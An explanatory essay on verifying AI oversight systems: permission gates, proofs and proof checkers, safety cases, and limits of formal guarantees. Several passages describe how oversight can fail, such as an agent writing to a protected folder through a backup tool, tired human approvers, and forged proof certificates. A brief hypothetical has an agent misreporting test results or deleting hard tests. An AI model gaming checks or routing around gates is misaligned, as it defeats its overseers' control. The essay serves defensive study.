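# Verifying AI oversight systems: specifications, proofs, safety cases and who checks the checker

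## What is there to verify in an AI oversight system?

An AI oversight system is the software, models and people that watch an AI system and can block, log or stop what it does. Developers build these systems mainly to oversee AI agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages, sometimes unattended for days. Developers have begun to offer outsiders two kinds of evidence that the oversight works: a mathematical proof that a piece of the software does what it should, and a safety case, which is a written argument that the whole arrangement is safe enough to use. Verifying an oversight system means that someone who did not produce this evidence checks it.

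### The parts

An oversight system for agents typically has five parts. The simplest is a set of permission rules, which fix in advance what the agent may do. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a software framework for running agents, writes the rules as a function. The function takes the proposed tool call, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force, and returns "allow", "ask a person" or "deny". In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sorts actions into tiers, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. File reads and searches go through automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review afterwards. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions require a further check.

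Rules have no effect unless code between the agent and its tools applies them. Computer scientists call this code a reference monitor. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor holds each action the agent attempts and writes a description of it (the type of action, the arguments and the surrounding messages). A policy engine then compares the description with the rules. The monitor releases the action to the tool if the verdict is "allow"; otherwise it blocks the action, and the agent gets a message back.

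Logs record what the agent proposed and what the gate decided. They are of little use if the agent can edit them, so *aiAuthZ* (2026) moves the decisions off the agent's machine to a separate gateway. The gateway holds the rules and the keys and adds every decision to an audit chain.

Another component is a model that reads transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A gate looks at only one action at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this is not enough for long tasks, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring, starting with probes on the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing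 model, an investigating agent and finally people.

The people in an oversight system respond to alarms. Under the August 2026 procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing something worrying. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central switch that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision, and also stops output if the switch itself goes down. If each step takes the full time allowed, an agent could carry on for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Much of the appeal of a gate is that it acts before the harm occurs.

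### A gate in front of a folder

A company might let an AI agent work on its computers, where the agent may read the folder of payroll records but must not change it unsupervised. A gate stands between the agent and the folder. To write to the folder, the agent sends the gate a request containing a file name and the new contents. The gate shows the request to a person and passes the write on to the folder only if the person approves.

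A formal specification is a statement in a mathematical language of what a program must do. For this gate, the English version is one sentence:

*The gate lets a write to the protected folder through only if a person has already approved that write.*

The formula is hardly longer:

$$\forall w\ \forall t:\quad \mathrm{Write}(w,t)\ \rightarrow\ \exists s<t:\ \mathrm{Approve}(w,s)$$

The formula means that, for any write request *w* and any time *t*, if the gate passes *w* to the folder at time *t*, then the gate received an approval of *w* at some earlier time *s*. Here *w* is the complete request, including its contents, so approval of one text does not carry over to another. The formula has no symbol for a person, so it requires an approval but does not specify who or what sent it.

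Real systems have specifications much like this one. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a permission system whose core checks every call an agent makes. By one of its theorems, a call that needs a reviewer's consent runs only after using up an approval issued earlier in the same task for exactly that operation and those arguments. This is a little stricter than the folder gate's formula, because each approval works only once.

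### Four questions about the gate

Somebody at the company announces that the gate is "verified". There are at least four things an outsider might want to know:

1. Does the code meet the specification?
2. Does the specification say what its authors meant?
3. Do the assumptions about the surroundings hold?
4. Does all this add up to acceptable safety?

A proof answers only the question about the code. People who hear "verified" easily assume the other three.

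**Code and specification.** Suppose a programming mistake makes the gate compare only file names. The agent asks to fix a typo in the salary file, gets approval, and then sends quite different contents under the same name. Testers might catch this, but they can try only some of the unlimited number of possible request sequences, while a proof covers all of them.

A short induction proves the formula for a correct version of the gate. Before the gate has done anything, it has let no write through, so the formula holds. After that, the gate can only record an approval that has arrived, refuse a write, or pass a write on. Recording and refusing put nothing in the folder, so they cannot make the formula false. The gate passes a write on only in the branch of the program where a search of the recorded approvals has found that exact write, so its approval came earlier. None of these moves breaks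 the formula, so it holds after any number of them. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues prove their approval theorem in the same way.

On real code, arguments like this can run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes in them. So the proof is written in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker applies fixed rules to accept or reject the finished proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how a human or a machine constructs the proof and a small trusted program verifies every step. The prover (whoever or whatever found the proof) need not be trustworthy, because a bad proof fails the check. Some provers also produce a certificate, a record that lets a simpler program confirm their answer. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on formally verified software, describes the extreme case, in which a person writes the specification, an AI system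 writes both the code and the proof, and the person needs only the checker.

That still leaves a checker to trust. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs), that checker is the kernel, which every proof must pass. Programmers have written several independent kernels because, according to Lean (2026), a disagreement between two kernels about a proof exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

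The kernel belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a "verified" verdict to be correct. For the folder gate, the trusted base also includes the compiler that turns the proved program into a running one, the operating system, and the code that carries approvals from the person's screen to the gate. The trusted base can be surprisingly large. In Agenra, the core is written and compiled in Lean, but its makers list as trusted the Python code that translates policies, the code that passes messages to and from the core, the code that connects the core to the tools, and Lean's own compiler and runtime.

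Proofs of this kind are still rare for agents. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review published in July, found 11 permission systems that formalise their policies to some degree and none that verifies the code enforcing them. Agenra appeared a month later with proofs about parts of its enforcement core, though its makers say they have not verified the complete integration. Enforcement code makes up a relatively small part of an agent, according to the review, so the size of the job is not much of an excuse. By comparison, de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts the C compiler that a team of AI agents built at Anthropic in two weeks at 100,000 lines and says that nobody was formally verifying it.

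**Specification and intention.** A proof checker compares a proof with a formula, but it cannot check whether the formula matches what the company wanted. The folder gate's formula, for instance, does not cover deleting files. Agenra describes a task in which the system had to send a colleague, Alice, a public summary of a private report once. The original policy required the message to be public but did not require it to be the summary, so the system would also have sent Alice unrelated public text. The enforcement code worked correctly, but the policy lacked a rule about where the text came from. Agenra adds one and notes that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. Only somebody who knows what the gate is for can notice the omission.

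Verification also has to cover the folder gate's surroundings. The proof about the gate shows that the folder is protected only if every write to the folder passes through the gate, only a person can send an approval, and the agent cannot alter the gate's program. Suppose the agent can also start the company's backup tool, which has its own write access to the disk. The agent could then use the tool to change the payroll records without going through the gate, even though the proof about the gate would still hold. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that where enforcement sits determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block.

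How well such assumptions hold varies by system. Agenra forbids the agent to issue approvals, but it enforces that boundary with a Python mechanism that its makers say does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that could run its own code inside the same process would presumably fall outside the guarantee. *aiAuthZ* aims for a stronger boundary by keeping rules and keys in a separate domain that the agent has no credentials for, so that even a hijacked agent cannot forge an approval. For both systems, the evidence that the boundary holds comes from inspecting the configuration and trying to break in.

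**Acceptable safety.** If the code, the formula and the surroundings are all in order, the company knows that a person approved every write to the folder, but not whether that person read any of them. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, which checks that an approval exists but not whether the reviewer judged well.

This gap looks wide. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence. Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers answered prompts while working on a coding task. Partway through, the organisers swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about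 5% after 50 or more prompts. An AI classifier that reviewed the same commands blocked 89% of them.

Anthropic published these numbers to support a change to its product, and the testers had no personal stake. A payroll manager who sees two requests a week may well do better. Even so, the testers did badly from the start, and the gate's formula does not depend on how tired or hurried the approver is.

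The company could hand the approvals to a classifier, but classifiers make errors too. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of such a classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it let 17% of them through. Simon Willison, a software developer, distrusts AI-based protections because they are non-deterministic, and prefers fixed limits on files and network connections. Fixed limits are easier to prove things about, but they suit actions that should never happen. The payroll folder has to change sometimes, so somebody or something must judge which changes are fine.

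### Joining the answers

A safety case is meant to bring the four answers together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which describes it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In safety-critical industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until they retire the system.

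For the folder gate, the top claim might be that, in this company's use, the agent is acceptably unlikely to do lasting damage to the payroll records. The machine-checked proof supports the part about the code. For the formula, the company could offer a written review by the people who run payroll. For the surroundings, it could offer an audit of who can write to the disk and a report from hired attackers. The last part needs measurements of how often approvers catch a bad write planted as a test and how much the backups could restore. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in AI safety cases into similar kinds, including tests, comparisons with a baseline, expert judgement, records from real operation and explanations of how a model works inside.

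A strong result for one part of an oversight system does not make up for a weak result for another. If the approvers catch one planted write in seven, a flawless proof about the code does not improve that rate. The reviewer of a safety case therefore looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if they were true.

A program checks the proof by applying fixed rules, but everything else an outsider has to check depends at least partly on somebody's judgement.

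| | Who produces it | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal specification | People who know what the gate is for, with someone who can write it as a formula | A reviewer who compares the formula with the purpose |
| Proof | A prover: a person, a solver (a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas) or an AI model | The proof checker |
| Proof checker | The developers of the proof assistant | Other programmers, who read its code and build independent checkers to compare |
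| Trusted base | Nobody produces it as a single thing; the system's builders list what is in it | A reviewer who looks for missing items and tests or audits the listed ones |
| Safety case | Usually the system's developer | A reviewer other than the author |

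## Why is checking a proof easier than finding one?

To find a proof, a person or program has to search through a huge number of possible steps, most of which lead nowhere. To check a finished proof, a program only has to go through the steps that worked. This difference makes an untrusted prover useful.

SAT solvers show the difference most simply. A solver takes a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause lists alternatives, such as "x or not y", at least one of which must hold. It returns "satisfiable" if some assignment of values meets all the clauses, and "unsatisfiable" if none does. An engineer could write clauses describing how the folder gate works, and add one requiring an unapproved write to reach the folder. "Satisfiable" would then mean that there is a way past the gate, and "unsatisfiable" that there is none, at least within the number of requests the clauses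 cover.

A solver that answers "satisfiable" can print the assignment it found, and anyone can check it by substituting the values. As Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the answer "unsatisfiable" comes with nothing to inspect. If that answer is wrong, it gives false assurance. A checker could try every assignment, but the number of assignments doubles with each variable. For 300 variables it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The solver therefore has to supply a certificate.

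### A refutation in two steps

Philipp works through a tiny example with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

This example is small enough to try every assignment. If x and y are both false, clause 1 fails. If only y is true, clause 2 fails. If only x is true, clause 3 fails. If both are true, clause 4 fails. The clauses are therefore unsatisfiable.

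A certificate gets to the same verdict without listing the assignments. It adds new clauses, each with a hint that names the earlier clauses to use, in order:

| Step | New clause | Hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

For step 5, the checker assumes that x is false, the opposite of the new clause. It follows the hint to clause 1, "x or y". Since x is false, y must be true. It then follows the hint to clause 2, "x or not y", where both x and not y are now false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and the checker adds "x" to the list as clause 5.

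Step 6 adds the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so can't be satisfied by any assignment. This time there is nothing to assume, and clause 5 makes x true. Clause 3, "not x or y", then makes y true. But clause 4 needs at least one of them to be false, which is a contradiction. Every added clause follows from the clauses before it, so an assignment that satisfied the original four would also have to satisfy the empty clause, which means no assignment satisfies the original four.

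The checker made no choices. Suppose the hint for step 5 had been 1, 3. With x false and y true, clause 3 holds, so there is no contradiction and the checker rejects the certificate. It does not try clause 2, although clause 2 would have worked. The solver makes all the choices, and it may have spent hours on dead ends that do not appear in the certificate. A faulty solver can waste checking time or produce a bad certificate for a correct answer, but a sound checker will never accept a wrong "unsatisfiable".

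The example uses the LRAT format, which includes the hints. An older certificate format, DRAT, leaves them out, so its checkers have to search for the useful clauses themselves. According to Philipp, a checker that never searches can be small enough to verify, and both people and AI agents have built verified checkers for such formats.

Algorithm designers use the same idea outside logic. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer. Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. An ordinary program prints 21. A certifying program also prints the multipliers −3 and 7, because

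$$-3\times 1071 + 7\times 462 = 21.$$

The checker confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the sum is right. Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 also divides the sum, which is 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. The check does not depend on how the program found the multipliers.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who wrote the LEDA library of algorithms, learned from a bug why a program should output evidence for its answers. One of their programs tested whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. A user sent them a network for which the program had answered "no", along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They later changed the program to output, with each "no", a forbidden pattern inside the network that a checker can confirm.

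### Two designs for proof assistants

The induction about the folder gate needs kinds of proof steps that a SAT certificate doesn't offer. Proof assistants provide them, and their designers have also separated finding a proof from checking it in two classic ways.

Robin Milner developed one of them in the 1970s for a system called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions). An earlier version of the system kept every proof in memory and tended to run out, so Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. In his design, a theorem is a protected type of data, and the programming language ensures that only functions in the kernel can create one. A kernel function might take the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and return the theorem "B". Users can therefore write search procedures as elaborate as they like. A buggy procedure may fail or prove something useless, but it cannot produce a theorem that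 the kernel's rules do not yield. Isabelle is a current proof assistant in this style.

In its pure form, Milner's design does not store proofs, so an outsider who wants to confirm a theorem has to run the whole development again with the same kernel. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had taken a different approach in Automath, a project he started in 1967, which stored the complete proof as an object. A proof assistant meets what people now call the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proof objects that a small independent program can check, so sceptics can write their own checker.

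Lean stores proofs as objects and can export them, so anyone who doubts its built-in checker can use another one. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, lists 36 checkers, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell and COBOL. Several are variants of one another, so fewer than 36 are independent. The Arena runs each checker on valid proofs and on 97 invalid ones, which helps catch the bugs that kernels occasionally have.

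Lean Kernel Arena's largest valid test is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which is 5.9 GB when exported. In the results for *Test "mathlib"*, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time and the fastest checker takes 63 seconds. Twenty-five of the 36 checkers accept the library, two wrongly reject it, and the others decline, crash or run out of time. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026) contains a plausible reason for such differences in speed. Asked why a checker called Nanoda was almost twice as fast as Lean's own kernel, Chris Bailey answered that Nanoda has only one job and can use simpler data structures. Mathlib took many people several years to write, so even half an hour is very little time for an independent check.

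### Code that arrives with its proof

In the 1990s George Necula, working with Peter Lee at Carnegie Mellon University, used this asymmetry to check code from untrusted sources. In their scheme, called proof-carrying code, the receiver publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may read. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys them. The receiver's computer uses the program it received to derive a formula that, if true, guarantees the program obeys the rules. It then checks that the proof establishes that formula. If it does, the program can run at full speed without further safety checks.

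The receiver does not need to know who wrote the program or whether somebody altered it on the way. An alteration that affects safety changes the formula, so the old proof fails the check. The supplier has the harder task of finding the proof, and the receiver has to trust only the rules, the step that builds the formula, and the checker.

That checker can reject safe programs. Linux lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into its kernel (the core of the operating system, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Before a program runs, a component called the eBPF verifier checks it for unsafe memory access. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes *s* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then writes at most 800 − *s* more bytes after them, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier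 tracks the starting point and the length of the second write separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so it calculates that the write might reach byte 1600.

A research project called BCF (the eBPF Certificate Framework) uses proof-carrying code to rescue such programs. Linux writes down a formula stating that the program reaches the suspicious write and the write goes out of bounds:

$$0\le s\le 800\ \ \wedge\ \ s+(800-s)>800$$

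An ordinary solver outside the Linux kernel refutes the formula and sends back a certificate. For this program, the certificate has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Much of it deals with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and its central fact is that *s* + (800 − *s*) equals 800. A checker inside the kernel goes through the steps. If they hold, the write is safe and the program can load.

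BCF's checker is about 5,000 lines of C, and nobody had verified it. When Cai and colleagues tried to formalise it, they found 13 bugs. One made the checker accept certain steps without checking them, whatever equation they contained. This was easy to miss because legitimate certificates often use those steps, which made up 7.2% of the steps in one set of real programs. Six bugs were in the proof rules, four came from missing checks, and two were memory errors.

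One of the faulty rules simplifies a comparison between two products. It is correct for ordinary integers but can fail when numbers are stored in a fixed number of bits, as they are in computers. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, so "64 × 2 < 0 × 2" is true. The rule replaces it with a condition that is false, because 64 is not less than 0. Since a single false equation is enough to refute any formula, the team built a 13-step certificate around this one, and BCF's checker accepted it as a refutation of every formula, including "true". The team also loaded forged certificates into Linux, and the version with BCF's checker accepted them. These were test builds with BCF's patches added, so ordinary installations are presumably not exposed.

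Keel is the replacement that Cai and colleagues published in November 2026. It reads the same certificates, and it comes with machine-checked proofs of three properties:

- It accepts a certificate only if the formula really is unsatisfiable.
- Its C code never does anything the C language leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it takes.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

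The proof that Keel is sound works like the argument about the folder gate. The checker starts with no conclusions, and each of its 50 rules adds only conclusions that follow from the formula being refuted. If the last conclusion is "false", then "false" follows from the formula, so nothing can satisfy the formula. The team discovered the faulty multiplication rule while working on this proof, because they could not prove the rule sound until they added a condition on the number of bits.

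The limit on time and memory matters because a hostile supplier can write a short certificate that refers to the same expressions over and over, which a naive checker would take exponentially long to unfold. Keel sets a budget in proportion to the size of the input, deducts from it before each operation that uses a lot of time or memory, and rejects the certificate if the budget runs out. None of the 1,891 certificates in the evaluation exhausted the budget.

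Verification did not make Keel slower than BCF's checker. The two gave the same results on all 1,588 real program files, and Keel was 1.3 times as fast overall. However, proving that Keel's roughly 6,600 lines of C match the specification took 52,398 lines of Lean. Cai and colleagues used Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon to help write the proofs and much of the program. They say correctness does not depend on these tools, because Lean checks every proof.

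### When the proof is very large

A checker's work grows with the length of the proof, and a short proof may not exist. Armin Haken showed in 1985 that this happens even with simple formulas. His example claims that *n* + 1 pigeons can fit into *n* holes with at most one in each. Refuting it takes exponentially many steps with resolution, the basic rule behind refutations like the one above. Stronger rules, which LRAT also permits, shorten that refutation. Proof size has also caused trouble in practice. ExoBPF, an earlier attempt at proof-carrying code for eBPF, ended after its proofs turned out to be very large, according to Cai and colleagues. Interactive proofs and debate try to avoid the problem by letting a checker question the prover instead of reading everything.

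According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines of Lean. Ullrich (2026) counted 60,475 files in the proof, compared with 8,312 in Mathlib.

Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to examine the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard describes trying to compile the proof on his own machine and quickly running out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that even on that machine, compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

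Checking the proof still took far less effort than finding it, which took dozens of agents and about 6 billion tokens of output. But few outsiders own a machine that can do the check, and Buzzard had to borrow his from the company whose work he was checking. Some of the work also had little to do with checking, because Lean source files contain commands that start small searches, and compiling the files repeats those searches. Compiling also runs the supplier's code, so Buzzard did it in a sandbox. Exported proof objects avoid both problems, but the export would be enormous for a proof of this size.

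The proof did not need to be 13 million lines long. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents produced a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. They had a head start, with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Even so, the result suggests that a reviewer can reasonably send back an unmanageable proof and ask for a shorter one.

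A shorter proof does not make the statement being proved any more likely to match the intended one. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Trying to prove that statement would expose the error, but a true statement that differs from the intended one can be proved without anyone noticing the difference. Of 290 recent OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not claimed that it did). Keel has the same limit because it relies on the eBPF verifier to build the formula. If the formula includes the wrong buffer size, Keel could accept a valid proof of it even though the program is dangerous.

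## Which parts of an oversight system can be proved correct?

Proving that part of an oversight system is correct requires a mathematical definition of "correct" for that part. Engineers can write one for permission rules, gates, sandboxes and logs, but nobody has yet written one for a monitor meant to detect when an agent is deceiving people.

| Part | A property engineers can write as a formula | What the formula leaves open |
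| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission rules | A request goes ahead only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it | Whether these are the right rules |
| Gate | No write reaches the folder without an earlier approval | Whether the approver judged well |
| Sandbox | Programs inside can change only the files and memory on a list | Whether the list is short enough |
| Log | Every action the gate releases has an entry, and nobody can alter or remove entries | Whether anyone notices what the entries show |
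| Monitor | Every transcript reaches the monitor, and an alarm pauses the run | Whether the monitor recognises deception |

### Rules, gates and sandboxes

Amazon's permission language Cedar, released in 2023, has proofs behind its rules. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids some kind of request, such as an agent writing to a payroll folder. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a machine-checked proof about how the policies combine. For a request *r*, a set *P* of permitting policies and a set *F* of forbidding ones, it amounts to

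$$\mathrm{Allow}(r)\ \leftrightarrow\ (\exists p\in P:\ p(r))\ \wedge\ \neg(\exists f\in F:\ f(r)).$$

So Cedar refuses a request that no policy mentions, and one matching prohibition outweighs any number of permissions.

Cedar skips a policy if it hits an error while evaluating it, for instance because the policy refers to information that the request lacks. A prohibition with such an error would silently stop applying. Cedar has a validator that checks policies before anyone uses them, and a second proof shows that a policy that passes cannot fail in this way, apart from a few kinds of error such as arithmetic overflow. These proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean. Amazon runs a separate version in Rust and tests it against the model on random inputs. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports 4 bugs found during the proofs and 21 found in testing.

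In December 2025 Amazon announced a service that checks AI agents' tool calls against Cedar policies. Cedar's theorem covers only how a set of policies yields a decision. Agenra was built for agents from the start, and its approval theorem covers which calls can run.

For sandboxes, the best-known proofs concern seL4, a very small operating-system core. Its developers proved, among other things, that a program running on it can change only the memory that its permissions cover. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the verification of seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. It also cites evidence that such effort is worthwhile. In an American military research programme called HACMS, vehicle control systems hardened with formal methods, including those of a manned helicopter, withstood determined attempts to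 break in.

AI has greatly reduced the work needed to produce proofs like these. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the libraries' compiled code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person with many AI agents built a whole computing stack in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design, and verified each layer to a stated grade. That person is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that other researchers could do the same. Still, the effort of proof is becoming a weaker excuse for leaving a gate unverified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people used to ask how to prove something about a system and now ask what they still can't prove.

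### Why deception has no formula

Suppose the company with the payroll folder adds a monitor model that reads the agent's transcripts and flags deception. Proving that the monitor works would require a formula that is true of deceptive transcripts and false of all others.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, discusses a similar case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts outside the conversation, so the formula would need a very detailed description of the world. The engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. According to the paper, the same difficulties arise for a requirement that an AI system never lie.

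Deception is an especially hard case because it depends on what the agent believes. An agent that reports that all the tests passed when two failed could be lying or mistaken, depending on whether it knew about the failures, and the transcript may look the same either way.

The company could settle for a proxy, such as a rule that the number of passed tests in the agent's report must equal the number in the test log. This rule is easy to write as a formula and worth checking, but an agent can still mislead people with true statements, for instance by deleting the difficult tests before running the rest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. A capable agent that has learned to satisfy the test-count rule would presumably deceive in ways the rule misses.

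Engineers can still prove things about the parts of the system around the monitor. The position paper recommends specifying safety for a whole system when engineers cannot specify it for a component. For example, nobody has a formula for correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but a car's designers can specify that the car must not hit anything. Similarly, the company could prove that the gate holds every action until the monitor has returned a score, and releases the action only if the score is below a threshold. That proof would cover every score the monitor might return, including wrong ones, but the company would still have to measure how often the scores are wrong.

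### Guaranteed Safe AI

The larger aim of Dalrymple and colleagues is to prove things about what an AI system does to the world. Their proposal has three components:

- A **world model** is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of each thing the AI system might do.
- A **safety specification** is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

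The certificate need not show that failure is impossible. It can also put a limit on the probability of failure, which one could write as

$$\Pr\nolimits_M(\text{the system violates the specification})\ \le\ \delta\quad\text{for every } M\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here δ is the largest risk society will accept. The formula ranges over a set 𝓜 of world models because the engineers may be unsure which one is right and have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to them.

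The paper grades possible versions of each component. The lowest level for world models is to have none. Above that are black-box simulators learned from data, then models that human experts have fully audited, then models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics. The top level again has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. The proof about the folder gate's code comes close to this, since it covers any sequence of requests from any agent. The gate's formula ranks lower, at level 3 of 7 for specifications, because it is a handwritten rule for a limited property. A monitor with instructions in English is at level 2. The scale for verifiers runs from no guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and ordinary testing falls well below the levels that the paper considers strong.

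Some of the paper's near-term examples are modest, including a machine that nobody can log into without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Others, such as household robots that never harm anyone, would need models of homes and the people in them.

### Can the model match the world?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no model of people or living cells will be exact enough to turn a proof into a guarantee about physical events. He notes that engineers used formal verification to rule out certain internal faults in the Perseverance rover's landing software, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely on Mars. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would be harder still, because it would require predicting the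 sequence's effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. When a proof relies on a world model and a specification, someone must still show that the model matches reality, so the proof only moves the difficulty to that step. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

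Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated much of this. Their first reply is that a world model can include its own unreliability. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

This makes the uncertainty explicit, but a useful guarantee requires a very small ε. If ε is one in a thousand, a guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with a probability of only about 37%. Raising that to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million. Because ε is estimated from tests or expert judgement, the certificate can be no more reliable than they are.

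They also reply that a model doesn't have to predict what people will do. It can include everything a person might do, and the proof must then hold in every case. For the payroll folder, the company could assume that the approver may approve anything, and then prove that the backups can still restore every record. This works well when the system can recover safely from bad choices. Otherwise the proof fails, because some permitted choice leads to disaster.

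They also argue that an AI system can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a safety proof has to cover every possible path, while an attacker's plan has to work along only one. The AI system's own model might also be as hard to audit as the rest of its network.

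One reply to Dickson is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but it answers Dickson only partly, because an explicit assumption can still be false. Stating the assumptions does let outsiders challenge them, and Hatfield-Dodds's threat modelling has much the same purpose.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the position paper, replied to Dickson that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. In the DNA synthesiser example, nobody can prove that arbitrary DNA is harmless, but it is much easier to prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list, because its software only has to compare sequences. The machine would still let through a pathogen missing from the list. The critics' case is strong against guarantees about human bodies and minds, but much weaker against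 guarantees about machines designed with a proof in mind.

### Checking the model while the machine runs

For physical machines, there is a practical way to deal with a doubtful model, which is to keep comparing it with the sensors. Imagine a robot driving straight towards a wall at distance *d*. Its controller chooses a speed *v*, and will choose again within *T* seconds. The safety rule is

$$vT\le d.$$

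After any time *t* up to *T*, the remaining distance is *d* − *vt*, which is at least *d* − *vT* and therefore not negative. So a robot that obeys the rule at every choice never hits the wall. If the wall is 10 cm away and the controller acts every 0.2 seconds, the highest speed allowed is 0.5 metres per second.

ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, derives monitors from a proof like this one. One monitor checks the controller's choice before the motors act on it. Another compares successive sensor readings with the model. If the robot should have moved at most 10 cm and the sensors show 12 cm, perhaps because the floor slopes, the model no longer describes the world and a fallback such as emergency braking takes over. Mitsch and Platzer proved that as long as the monitors' checks pass, the model allows the robot's real motion, so the safety proof applies to it. The controller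 can be anything, including a neural network, because the proof does not rely on it.

VeriPhy, by Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), extends the guarantee to the machine code that runs on the robot. It turns a proved model into a controller program with these monitors built in, and proves that safety carries over at each step of the translation. The team ran the resulting program on an ordinary small robot. The guarantee still assumes that the physical surroundings behave as the model predicts, which the monitors check as the robot moves.

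A monitor of this kind may detect a departure from the model too late to prevent a collision. It also requires equations of motion, which nobody has for a payroll manager or a conversation with a chatbot, so the method does not apply to most of what AI agents do in offices.

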